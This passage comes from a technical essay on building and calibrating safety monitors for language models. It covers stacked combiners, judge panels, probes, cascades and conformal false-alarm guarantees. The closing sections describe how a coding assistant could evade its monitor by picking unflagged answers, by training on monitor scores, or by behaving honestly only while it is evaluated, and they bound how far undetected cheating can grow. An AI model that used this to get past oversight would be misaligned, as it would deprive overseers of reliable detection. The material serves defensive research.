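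The larger cause is that both monitors' false alarms count toward the same 1% limit. When WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard each flag 1% of harmless requests, together they flag 1.8%, because they mostly flag different ones. To bring the pair back to 1%, both thresholds must rise until each monitor flags only a little over 0.5%. At 0.5%, WildGuard alone misses 221 of the 344 requests and gpt-oss-safeguard alone misses 238. At the original thresholds, the pair misses only 108, but gpt-oss-safeguard alone misses 116 at the same 1.8% false-positive rate.

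#### When averaging ranks helps

Rank averaging had fewer misses than the either-flags rule in 13 of the 21 pairs, but only the best pair, with 133 misses, beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone. It did worse in all six pairs that included Llama Guard 3. An average with equal weights gives the weaker monitor as much influence as the stronger one, so Llama Guard 3's low ranks for harmful requests offset high ranks from better monitors.

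In seven of the 21 pairs, the two monitors' miss counts are within 25 of each other, and averaging always beats the better monitor. In the other 14, the counts differ by more than 50, and averaging is always worse than the better monitor. Equal weights therefore worked only for monitors of similar strength. This suggests that learned weights might help in the other pairs, but the study did not train a combiner to check.

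The smaller differences are uncertain. The 95% interval for the best pair's 163 misses is 145 to 180, which includes both the 149 expected under independence and the 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard. Between 17% and 25% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts changed from one run to the next, and it had 153 misses by majority vote over three runs but 162 in a separate test of thresholds. The figure of 133 is the lowest of 21 results on the same requests, so it is probably slightly too low.

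#### Shared causes of misses

The monitors overlap partly because they treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, the study took indirect requests that Gemma had answered and changed Qwen3Guard's activations without changing the text. It added the average difference between the activations for blunt and indirect versions of requests. Qwen3Guard's flag rate on the indirect requests rose from 26% to 100%.

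Retraining one monitor helped more than combining two. The study fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests, each in three wordings. On 88 of the 344 requests held out of training, retraining cut the monitor's miss rate from 78% to 6%. It also raised the share of prompts wrongly flagged from 0.4% to 9.4% on a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program.

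The two trained probes were scored on held-out data, because their training data came from a different dataset. The text classifiers came ready-made, and their training data may have included some of the public benchmark requests. But nearly all the indirect versions were newly written, so the classifiers are unlikely to have trained on those exact texts.

### Learning the weights with few labels

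In *StackingNet*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small combiner for language models that are available only as a paid service, with no access to their internals. For ratings, the combiner is a weighted sum of the models' answers plus a constant. For classification, it weights each model's vote for a class. The weights cannot be negative in either case.

In one test, six language models rated research papers from four datasets of 1,000 papers each, aiming to match the average rating from human reviewers. StackingNet was given human ratings for ten papers in each dataset. On every dataset, it had a lower average error than any single model or a plain average of the models' ratings.

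In another test, ten language models answered questions from eight classification datasets, and StackingNet learned from labels for 10% of the examples. It beat a plain majority vote on six datasets, by up to 4.2 percentage points. It beat the best single model on five, but by less than one point each time. That comparison favours the single model, because a developer would first have to identify the best of the ten.

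Requiring weights to be non-negative matters when labels are scarce. Li and colleagues also used StackingNet to combine ten models that rated photographs of faces on a scale of 1 to 7, using about 14 labelled photographs. Ordinary linear regression had an average error of 1.64, which fell to 0.61 with non-negative weights. The full StackingNet method reached 0.51. The earlier finding that this constraint barely affects classifiers came from experiments with more labels for each weight.

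A learned combiner can also fail badly. On CivilComments, a benchmark for detecting toxic online comments, logistic regression scored 50% on a measure that gives both classes equal weight, which is what it would score by giving every comment the same verdict. Majority voting scored 64.4% and StackingNet 65.8%.

For classification, StackingNet also learns from unlabelled examples by giving more weight to models that agree with the weighted majority. When several models make the same mistake, their agreement can raise their weights. Li and colleagues state that their method relies on the models' errors being independent given the true label.

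Training the combiner takes seconds, but the system must run all six or ten models on every input. It is doubtful whether the base predictions were held out, because the classification questions come from public benchmarks, including MMLU. One of the ten base models is Llama 2, whose training data overlapped with MMLU.

### Panels of language-model judges

*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compares ways of combining language models that judge other models' answers. Some of its tasks are close to monitoring. In one, the judges decide whether an answer to a jailbreak prompt is unsafe, and in another they look for code that passes its public tests but fails hidden ones.

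They tested four main approaches:

- **Best single judge:** the judge that does best on validation examples scores everything.
- **Reliability jury:** every judge votes, and more reliable judges get more weight.
- **Stacking:** a ridge or logistic regression combines the outputs of all the judges.
- **Selected panel:** a judge joins only if it reduces error on validation examples by enough to justify its cost, and some judges score only certain kinds of input.

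Let $\eta_S$ be the best prediction of the label from the outputs of panel $S$. The value of adding judge $j$ is the resulting fall in expected squared error, which equals

$$g(j \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\left[(\eta_{S\cup\{j\}} - \eta_S)^2\right].$$

An exact copy of a judge already on the panel has zero value because it never changes the best prediction. An inaccurate judge can still have a high value if it distinguishes cases that the other judges don't.

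The table shows squared error on test examples, averaged over ten random splits of the data. A call to a language model counts as 1 unit of resource use, and an automatic check, such as running tests, counts as 0.1.

| Task | Best single judge | Reliability jury | Stacking | Selected panel | Cost of selected panel | Cost of calling all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 0.118 | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.109 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
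| Code that overfits public tests | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Reasoning in maths answers | 0.235 | 0.196 | 0.196 | 0.214 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Choosing the answer that follows instructions | 0.218 | 0.206 | 0.180 | 0.188 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Choosing the preferred answer (RewardBench) | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Difficult maths | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.068 | 1.7 | 5.0 |

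Stacking beat the best single judge on all six tasks, and on two others where the jury's results are not reported. On unsafe answers, the selected panel came within about 2% of stacking's error at a third of the cost. On RewardBench, the panel's error was 45% higher than stacking's, so calling every judge helped more there. These costs assume that the information used to choose judges for each input is already available.

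#### Correlated errors

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of repeated judges by adding four exact copies of one judge to the pool. Because the jury then counted that judge's verdict five times, its error rose from 0.138 to 0.159 on unsafe answers and from 0.206 to 0.286 on instruction-following. The selected panel ignored the copies, and its error did not change.

Real judges are rarely exact copies, but they may share training data and biases. If $M$ judges have errors with the same variance $v$, a mean of zero and a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair, the error of their average has variance

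$$v\,\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}.$$

With seven judges and a correlation of 0.5, this is $0.57v$, about the same as with two independent judges. Adding more judges cannot bring it below $0.5v$. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit in which Guneet Kohli also found that a panel can provide much less information than its number of judges suggests.

Zhu and colleagues used separate examples to fit the combinations, select judges and measure the final error. The judges were ready-made models, so the study had not trained them on the answers they scored for the combiner. As with StackingNet, the tasks are public benchmarks that may have been in some judges' pretraining data.

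### Reusing the monitored model's own computation

Running several language models on every input may take too much compute for a large service. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues instead built classifiers that detect biological-weapons prompts by reusing computation the monitored model had already done.

One design is a linear probe that scores each token, or short piece of text. If $s_t$ is the score of token $t$, the probe keeps a running average

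$$m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1},$$

starting from $m_0=0$, and reports the highest value it reaches. A plain average over a 1,000-token prompt would hide ten suspicious tokens, but a running average rises within a few tokens. The other main design copies the model's final layer and retrains it as a classifier, using the original model's output from the layers below. The monitored model itself does not change.

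The table gives the extra computation as a share of the monitored model's own. Anthropic does not publish the details needed for exact figures, so the values for the probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative.

| Monitor | Extra computation | Performance on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Running-average probe | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as a separate classifier that costs 25% |

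Each design also served as the first stage of a cascade, with a classifier as large as the monitored model as the second stage. If the probe sends 5% of harmless prompts to the classifier, monitoring takes on average about 5.1% of the monitored model's computation, compared with 100% for running the classifier on every prompt. With the best first stages, computation fell more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance.

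Sometimes the two stages together did slightly better than the large classifier alone. A cascade flags a prompt only if both stages find it suspicious, so the first stage can remove some of the second stage's false alarms. The either-flags rule instead adds the first stage's false alarms to the second's. But a cascade misses every harmful prompt that the first stage passes as safe, and Cunningham and colleagues did not test it against people trying to exploit that weakness.

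The test prompts were held out, and some disguised requests in ways that were absent from the training data. The cascade has fixed thresholds and no trained combiner, so the study did not need held-out scores for a second level, but it produced some anyway. Each classifier trained for exactly one epoch, and the study used its loss on the last 100 batches, about 3,200 prompts, to measure performance on the training distribution. These losses are single-pass, held-out results if each was computed before the model trained on that batch.

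Loss was a poor guide to performance on the test prompts. Classifiers with only a few retrained layers did far better on these prompts than much smaller models with similar losses. A combiner trained on single-pass scores would probably give such classifiers too little weight for unfamiliar attacks, even though the scores were properly held out.

### When is a learned combiner better than a fixed rule?

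A learned combiner needs enough labelled bad outputs, base models with different errors, and scores that keep the same meaning after training.

#### Enough labelled bad outputs

Bad outputs are usually rare. If 1% of the coding assistant's answers cheat, a developer must label about 5,000 randomly chosen answers to find 50 cheats. With 50 cheats and a true miss rate of 40%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 7 percentage points. The best pair of safety monitors, combined by averaging their ranks, missed 39% of the 344 requests, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 44%, so a developer could not reliably tell them apart with 50 examples.

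The number of labels needed also depends on the combiner. Seven yes-or-no judges can produce 128 patterns of verdicts. With 500 labels, a combiner that learns a separate probability for each pattern would have about four examples per pattern on average, and fewer for rare ones. A logistic regression on the same verdicts has only eight parameters. With very few labels, equal or non-negative weights are safer than unrestricted ones.

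#### Errors that differ

Learned weights are most useful when the base models differ in strength but make partly different mistakes. Suppose monitor A's scores have an error variance of $a$, monitor B's a larger variance of $b$, and the covariance between the errors is $c$. If both errors average zero and the weights sum to one, the weights that minimise squared error are

$$w_A = \frac{b-c}{a+b-2c}, \qquad w_B = \frac{a-c}{a+b-2c}.$$

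Suppose monitors A and B have error variances $a=0.04$ and $b=0.09$, and their errors have covariance $c=0.02$. Weighting them equally gives an error variance of 0.0425, which is worse than using A alone. The best weights are 0.78 for A and 0.22 for B, which reduce the variance to 0.036. A learned combiner can therefore benefit from the weaker monitor even when simple averaging would increase the error.

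If $c$ rises to 0.04, B's weight falls to zero, and above that it becomes negative, so a combiner that allows only non-negative weights would give B zero weight. When both monitors miss the same cheats, retraining a base model on the missed examples is likely to help more than a better combiner, as it did for Qwen3Guard.

#### Stable calibration

A combiner's weights are correct only while the base scores keep the same meaning. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* repeated its threshold test on harmless requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of chatbot conversations. Thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat requests flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M requests, depending on the monitor. When scores shift by different amounts for different monitors, both the combiner's learned weights and its final threshold can become wrong.

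Some scores are unreliable even on the original data. Many of gpt-oss-safeguard's scores are so close to 1 that its threshold was within $10^{-8}$ of 1, and some verdicts depended on numerical noise. A logistic regression on the raw scores would treat most of those values as identical, while converting them to log-odds or ranks could magnify tiny random differences. Before training a combiner on such a model, the developer can run the model several times on the same examples to check whether its scores are stable. If they aren't, averaging several runs or using only the model's yes-or-no verdict may work better.

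A fixed rule also needs a new threshold when scores shift, but the developer can set it using only harmless examples. Updating a learned combiner's weights requires new labelled bad outputs as well. If a monitor's base models change often, the extra labelling may outweigh a small gain in accuracy.

### Has anyone compared in-sample and held-out training directly?

None of these studies compares training a monitor's combiner on in-sample scores with training the same combiner on held-out scores. Lahlou and colleagues argue that an error predictor trained on in-sample errors would underestimate uncertainty, but their main experiments do not test this separately. The clearest direct comparisons still come from the gene studies, where in-sample predictions received far too much weight.

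A developer who fine-tunes a classifier could fit one combiner to its in-sample scores and another to its out-of-fold scores. Testing both combiners on the same new answers, at the same false-positive rate, would show how much fitting to in-sample scores reduces detection. The difference may be small after one epoch of fine-tuning and larger after several, since repeated training gives the classifier more opportunity to memorise its labels. This comparison is often impossible for ready-made guards and judges, because the developer can't remove an example from their training data.

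## What can be promised if the monitored system stays the same?

A developer who sets the threshold on a separate calibration set can promise a limit on the false-positive rate, however the monitor was trained. A limit on the miss rate also requires labelled bad outputs, which are harder to collect.

A calibration set lets the developer test the finished monitor on examples that neither the base models nor the combiner has trained on. Held-out base scores alone don't support either promise, because the combiner has trained on the labels that go with those scores and the developer may have retrained the base models since.

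### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the developer sets aside 999 acceptable answers from the coding assistant, scores them with the finished monitor, and puts the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The monitor flags a new answer only if its score is strictly above the threshold.

The promise rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the 999 old answers and the new one could come in any order without changing their joint probability. If the new answer is acceptable, its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. With $n$ acceptable answers and the threshold at the $k$-th highest score $S_{(k)}$,

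$$P\left(S_{n+1} > S_{(k)}\right) \le \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

The two sides are equal when no scores are tied. Ties can only lower the probability, since a score equal to the threshold doesn't cause a flag. A 1% limit requires at least 99 acceptable answers, and a 0.1% limit requires at least 999.

This is a form of split conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves that the guarantee holds for any scoring function, even a very poor one. For example, the combiner that learned to copy the memorising base model gives 40% of honest answers the highest possible score. The tenth-highest calibration score is then also the maximum score, so the monitor never flags anything. Its false-positive rate stays within the promised 1%, but it misses every cheat. Held-out training signals still matter because they affect how many cheats the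 monitor catches at the promised false-positive rate.

As with prompts and settings, choosing between combiners on the same answers invalidates the result. A developer who calibrates 20 combiners and keeps the one that catches the most cheats is more likely to pick one whose threshold happens to be too low.

### What the 1% averages over

The 1% is an average over both the new answer and the random choice of calibration answers. Once the developer has drawn a particular calibration set, the monitor has a fixed true false-positive rate, which may be higher or lower than 1%. If the answers are independent draws from one distribution and no scores are tied, this rate varies between calibration sets according to a beta distribution:

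$$\text{false-positive rate} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\ n+1-k).$$

For $k=10$ and $n=999$, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points across calibration sets. It is above 1% for about 46% of calibration sets and above 1.6% for about 5% of them.

A developer who wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 1% needs a stricter threshold. With 999 answers, it is the fifth-highest score. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number $m$ of independent acceptable examples for a limit $\alpha$ that may fail with probability $\delta$:

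$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

At 95% confidence, this is 59 examples for a 5% limit, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Exchangeability alone is not enough for this stronger promise, because exchangeable answers can share a common influence, and collecting more of them then may not bring the measured rate closer to the true one.

### Topics, users and whole tasks

A marginal guarantee limits only the overall false-alarm rate, so the rate can be higher for some topics or users. Suppose 90% of acceptable answers concern ordinary code and 10% concern test files. If the monitor flags 0.5% of the ordinary-code answers and 5.5% of the test-file answers, the overall rate is 1%, but programmers working on test files get false alarms eleven times as often as those working on ordinary code.

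A conditional guarantee limits the false-alarm rate within each group. The developer can do this for topics by setting a separate threshold for each one, using only acceptable answers on that topic. At a 1% limit, 50 topics need at least 99 answers each, or 4,950 in total. This approach can't be extended to every possible input. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this limit for prediction sets, which list the plausible labels for an input. If the guarantee must hold for each value of a continuous input, the sets can be no more informative than sets that ignore the data.

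The promise also depends on what counts as one case. If a monitor flags 5% of acceptable attempts and an agent makes ten independent attempts at a task, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. To limit false alarms per task, the developer can calibrate on the highest score in each acceptable task.

Gao tested thresholds of this kind on stacked monitors. Each monitor combined a text-based model with a probe and learned the combination from out-of-fold predictions. Gao set the thresholds using separate acceptable cases and a 95% confidence level. The monitors predicted a property of the input or the system's future behaviour rather than scoring finished outputs.

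| What the monitor predicts | Acceptable calibration cases | False alarms, 5% limit | Bad cases caught | False alarms, 10% limit | Bad cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an input is high-stakes | 69 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Whether a model will refuse | 372 | 2.1% | 71% | 7.2% | 77% |
| Whether an agent will follow injected instructions | 100 | 0% | 3% | 20% | 58% |
| Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 23 | No valid threshold | – | No valid threshold | – |

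For refusals and high-stakes inputs, false alarms stayed within the limits, but the monitors missed 23% to 36% of positive cases. The refusal results exclude 207 test requests that also appeared in the training data. The browser test had too few acceptable cases to set either threshold.

In the injection test, the 10% threshold produced false alarms in 15 of 75 acceptable cases. The probe alone produced 14, and Gao calculates that the probability of 14 or more would be about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The two sets came from different user tasks, which probably explains the high rate. False-positive rates can also differ between groups in ways the marginal rate doesn't show. At the 5% limit, the text-based model flagged 2 of the 75 acceptable cases. Both involved the messaging service Slack, where its false-positive rate was 14%, though two false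 alarms are too few to estimate that rate reliably.

### What zero misses can show

To estimate how often the monitor misses bad outputs, the developer needs labelled bad outputs that were not used to train it, because a calibration set containing only acceptable answers gives no information about misses.

Suppose the monitor catches all 300 cheating answers in an independent test. If the true miss rate were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

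$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. With no misses in a sample of size $n$, the bound is about $3/n$. A single miss among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The 300 answers must be independent. If they consist of ten near-identical solutions to each of 30 tasks, and the monitor always catches or misses all ten together, the test contains only 30 independent results and the upper bound is 9.5%.

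The bound also applies only to the kind of bad outputs in the test. Because real cheats are rare, developers may write the examples themselves or instruct a language model to cheat. Such examples tend to show cheating people already know about, and they may be more obvious than the assistant's own cheats. A monitor can miss less obvious cases, as Qwen3Guard did with most of the harmful requests that were worded indirectly.

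Suppose 80% of the assistant's real cheats resemble the test examples, and the monitor misses 1% of them. The other 20% use a method nobody thought to test, and the monitor misses 60% of those. The overall miss rate is then 12.8%, even though the test result was accurate for the examples in the test.

To collect real cheats, reviewers need to label a random sample that includes unflagged answers, or find cheats by a method that doesn't depend on the monitor's scores. A sample drawn from the monitor's own flags would contain only cheats it had caught.

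### Thresholds from fold predictions

A calibration set uses labels that could otherwise help train the monitor. To avoid this, a developer might set the threshold from out-of-fold scores and apply it to the monitor retrained on all the data. This often works in practice, but it has no general guarantee because the out-of-fold scores come from models trained on only part of the data, not from the retrained monitor.

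Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the problem with an artificial training method whose model always outputs 0 if the number of training examples is even and 1 if it is odd. With 45 acceptable answers split into five folds of nine, each fold model trains on 36 answers and outputs 0, so the threshold is 0. The final model trains on all 45 and outputs 1, so the monitor flags every acceptable answer.

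#### Jackknife+ and CV+

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, avoid this failure by using the fold models for the new prediction too. Their method gives a range for a numerical label, such as the number of hidden tests that a solution will fail. Let $\hat\mu_{-i}$ be the model trained without example $i$, and let $R_i = |y_i - \hat\mu_{-i}(x_i)|$ be its error on that example. The jackknife+ range for a new input $x$ is

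$$\Big[\,q^-_\alpha\{\hat\mu_{-i}(x) - R_i\},\ \ q^+_\alpha\{\hat\mu_{-i}(x) + R_i\}\Big],$$

where $q^-_\alpha$ is the $\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$-th smallest of the $n$ values and $q^+_\alpha$ is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest. The ordinary jackknife would centre the range on the prediction of a model retrained on everything. CV+ is the K-fold version, in which $\hat\mu_{-i}$ is the model trained without example $i$'s fold.

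The coverage of such a range is the probability that it contains the true label. Barber and colleagues prove that jackknife+ has coverage of at least $1-2\alpha$ if the examples are exchangeable and the training method ignores their order. For CV+, the bound is lower by at most $\sqrt{2/n}$. A range based on a separate calibration set has coverage of at least $1-\alpha$.

#### Why the error limit doubles

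A closely related method, cross-conformal prediction, works directly with scores. For a monitor, each fold model scores the new answer and the acceptable answers in the fold it did not train on. If $s_k$ is the score from the model trained without fold $k$, the new answer's rank within that fold gives

$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i \text{ in fold } k : s_k(x_i) \ge s_k(x)\}}{1 + n/K}.$$

The monitor flags the answer if the average of the $K$ values is low enough. Each value is valid on its own, meaning that for an acceptable answer, the probability that $p_k \le t$ is at most $t$. But the probability that the average is at most $t$ can be $2t$. Suppose there are two folds and $p_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Let $p_2 = 0.02 - p_1$ when $p_1$ is below 0.02, and $p_2 = p_1$ otherwise. Both values are uniform, but their average is 0.01 whenever $p_1$ is below 0.02, which happens 2% of the time.

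With a separate calibration set, one finished monitor puts all answers in a single order, so only 1% of them can be in the top 1%. With held-out predictions, different models compare different pairs of answers, so the results can be circular, with A scoring above B, B above C, and C above A. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a case in which seven of ten examples each score above at least six others, whereas a single order would allow only four.

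With 1,000 acceptable answers, ten folds and a target of 1%, the cross-conformal bound on the false-positive rate is about 3.8%. Leaving out one answer at a time lowers the bound to 2%, but requires training 1,000 versions of the monitor.

These are worst cases. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) reports that jackknife+ and CV+ usually reach about $1-\alpha$ coverage in practice. For jackknife+, coverage provably approaches that level under a stability condition similar to the one for rolling validation. This condition is also hard to verify for a fine-tuned language model. Barber and colleagues describe a more cautious version of jackknife+ that guarantees $1-\alpha$ without the stability condition, but found it generally too conservative.

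For a stacked monitor, each fold version must include its own base models and combiner, and every version must score each new answer. With ten folds, this takes about ten times the computation of one monitor. A separate calibration set is usually better unless labels are very scarce.

### Monitors that act during generation

Some monitors score an output while the system is still producing it, so they can stop a bad answer early. A long answer gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm, so limiting the false-positive rate at each step would not be enough.

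Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a simple solution called the CRC Monitor, after conformal risk control. A separate model, the verifier, estimates after each step how likely the output is to be safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this score falls below a fixed threshold $\lambda$. Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the share of $n$ safe calibration outputs that would trigger an alarm at any step. The threshold is

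$$\hat\lambda = \max\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon\right\}.$$

This limits the probability of a false alarm anywhere in a safe output to $\varepsilon$, averaged over calibration sets. With 999 safe calibration outputs and a 1% limit, it allows nine false alarms among them, as does the tenth-highest-score rule. A stricter version, UCB, keeps the actual false-alarm rate within the limit with a chosen level of confidence.

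#### Test design

One experiment monitored solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 26%. A verifier trained to judge mathematical reasoning scored each step, and OpenAI's o3-mini labeled the solutions by comparing their final answers with the correct ones.

Two other experiments monitored for harmful content. One used Anthropic's Red Teaming data, in which people try to get harmful responses from a language model over several turns, and its verifier was Llama Guard. The other used FineHarm, which contains single exchanges, and its verifier had been fine-tuned to detect harm token by token.

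Schirmer and colleagues compared their monitors with e-valuator, which trains a separate classifier for each step on the whole history of scores and uses the results in a sequential statistical test. All the monitors received the same verifier scores and calibration set.

#### Results

The CRC Monitor kept its average false-alarm rate within the limit on every dataset. One version of e-valuator exceeded the limits of 5% and 10% on the Mistral solutions. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article about the study, gives these approximate results at a limit of 20%:

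| Outputs monitored | Bad outputs caught, CRC | Bad outputs caught, e-valuator | Point of alarm, CRC | Point of alarm, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The point of alarm is the average share of the output that the system had produced when the monitor raised the alarm. The average covers only the bad outputs that the monitor caught, so the Red Teaming comparison is hard to interpret. E-valuator caught many more conversations there, and the additional ones may have become recognisable as bad only near the end.

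The single threshold therefore matched the more complex method on three of the four sets of outputs. The quality of the verifier mattered more. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics verifier with Mistral's own token probabilities, the share of wrong solutions caught at a 30% false-alarm limit fell from over 90% to about 50%. They suggest that future work combine several signals. A stacked monitor would do this, and the developer could calibrate its final score in the same way.

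The same method can limit the miss rate if the calibration set contains labelled bad outputs. In the MATH experiment, it kept the miss rate within the chosen limit, but strict limits led to many false alarms, especially for Claude Haiku. With one threshold, a developer can limit either type of error but has to accept the resulting rate of the other.

### Assumptions behind the promises

All of these guarantees depend on the following conditions:

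- The calibration or test examples represent the outputs that the monitor will score, with the same mix of tasks and users. Gao's injection test shows how far a rate can exceed its limit when they don't.
- The examples are exchangeable with new ones, or independent where the promise includes a confidence level. Related answers count as one case.
- The developer has not used the examples to train the monitor or to choose between designs, and does not change the monitor afterwards without calibrating it again.
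- The labels are correct. If reviewers mislabel high-scoring honest answers as cheats and leave them out of the calibration set, the threshold will be too low and the monitor will raise more false alarms than promised.
- The monitored system does not adapt to the monitor. If the coding assistant trains on the monitor's verdicts, its new answers depend on the monitor in a way that the calibration answers did not. A new score is then no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and the 1% limit no longer follows.

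## Why does adaptation weaken the guarantee?

An assistant that adapts may give more of the kinds of answers that a monitor misses, even if the monitor never changes. The earlier limits depend on old and new answers being exchangeable. When they aren't, the error rates can shift, and how far they can shift depends on how much the assistant's answers change.

### Four routes of adaptation

The coding assistant can adapt without any change to its weights. If it receives the monitor's verdict before it submits anything, it can write 16 answers and submit one that the monitor didn't flag.

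When developers put the monitor's score in the reward, as Jiang and colleagues did, each training update changes the weights to make low-scoring answers more likely. An answer can score low because it is honest or because it cheats in a way the monitor misses, and the reward does not distinguish between the two.

Developers can also adapt the assistant to the monitor without training on its verdicts, by using them to choose which version to release. Suppose a team has 20 saved versions of the assistant and releases the one with the fewest flags. If 19 versions cheat in ways the monitor catches and one cheats in a way it misses, the team will probably release the version whose cheating went undetected.

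An assistant can adjust to a monitor even if it never receives the monitor's verdicts. Its pretraining data may describe how monitors work, and it may reason about what a monitor would find suspicious. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. An assistant that can do this might answer honestly while developers collect the calibration set and cheat afterwards.

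### How much can the undetected rate grow?

The undetected rate is the share of all answers that are bad and that the monitor doesn't flag. If 10% of answers are bad and the monitor misses 1% of those, the undetected rate is 0.1%.

Write $P(y)$ for the probability of answer $y$ before adaptation and $Q(y)$ for its probability afterwards, and let $E$ be the set of bad, unflagged answers. If no answer has become more than $B$ times as likely, then

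$$Q(E) = \sum_{y\in E} Q(y) \ \le\ \sum_{y \in E} B\,P(y) = B\,P(E).$$

The undetected rate therefore grows by at most a factor of $B$. Statisticians call this a change-of-measure bound. It holds for any monitor, as long as the monitor and the definition of a bad answer stay the same. The same argument applies to the false-positive rate if $P$ and $Q$ cover only acceptable answers.

#### Selection among several answers

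If the assistant writes $n$ independent answers and submits one, $B$ is at most $n$. It can submit $y$ only if at least one of the $n$ answers is $y$, which has a probability of at most $nP(y)$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution when the assistant submits the answer with the highest reward and no two answers have the same reward. If $F(y)$ is the probability that a random answer has a reward no higher than that of $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that its reward is strictly lower, then

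$$Q(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

The undetected rate rises most when undetected cheats have higher rewards than all other candidates. The assistant then submits an undetected cheat whenever any of its $n$ candidates is one, so a rate of 0.1% becomes $1-0.999^n$. This is 1.6% for $n=16$ and 63% for $n=1{,}000$.

Whether selection gets near these figures depends on what else the assistant selects for. Suppose 90% of answers are honest, the monitor flags 1% of honest answers, and the assistant retries until the monitor passes an answer. The monitor passes 89.2% of all answers, so the undetected rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.1/89.2, or 0.11%. In the worst case, the task is so hard that only cheats pass the visible tests, and the assistant looks for an answer that passes both the tests and the monitor. It will then submit an undetected cheat whenever it finds one.

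#### Training

Training can make a rare answer thousands of times as likely, so a useful value of $B$ is often unavailable. Developers usually track an average instead, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and the old system:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_y Q(y)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}.$$

With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Sorting answers into two groups, undetected cheats and everything else, cannot increase the divergence. This fact is known as the data-processing inequality. If the undetected rate goes from $p$ to $q$, it follows that

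$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\ \le\ D(Q\,\|\,P).$$

Solving for the largest possible $q$ gives the limits in the lower half of this table. All rows start from an undetected rate of 0.1%.

| Adaptation | Highest possible undetected rate |
|---|---|
| Best of 16 answers | 1.6% |
| Best of 100 answers | 9.5% |
| Best of 1,000 answers | 63% |
| Shift of 0.01 nats | 0.8% |
| Shift of 0.1 nats | 3.7% |
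| Shift of 1 nat | 22% |
| Shift of 2 nats | 39% |

The divergence must cover whole answers. A shift of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over an answer of 1,000 tokens.

Either bound can be the tighter one. If a few answers become 1,000 times as likely but the total shift is only 0.01 nats, the bound with $B$ allows an undetected rate of up to 100%, while the divergence bound limits it to 0.8%. The bound with $B$ is tighter when the system selects among a few answers. Beirami and colleagues prove that choosing the best of $n$ answers shifts the distribution by at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. For $n=16$ this is 1.84 nats, which alone would allow an undetected rate of 36%, whereas the bound with $B=16$ allows 1.6%.

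A common form of training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the old system. The ideal solution multiplies the old probability of each answer $y$ by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r(y)$ is the answer's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by $R$, no answer becomes more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it was before.

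Suppose the hard task gives a reward of 1 for passing the tests and subtracts 1 for a flag. Honest answers fail the tests and earn 0, and here the monitor flags none of them. Detected cheats also earn 0, while undetected cheats earn 1. With $\beta=0.2$, training makes the undetected cheats $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely relative to all other answers:

| | Honest | Detected cheats | Undetected cheats | Miss rate |
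|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1% |
| After training | 78.4% | 8.6% | 12.9% | 60% |

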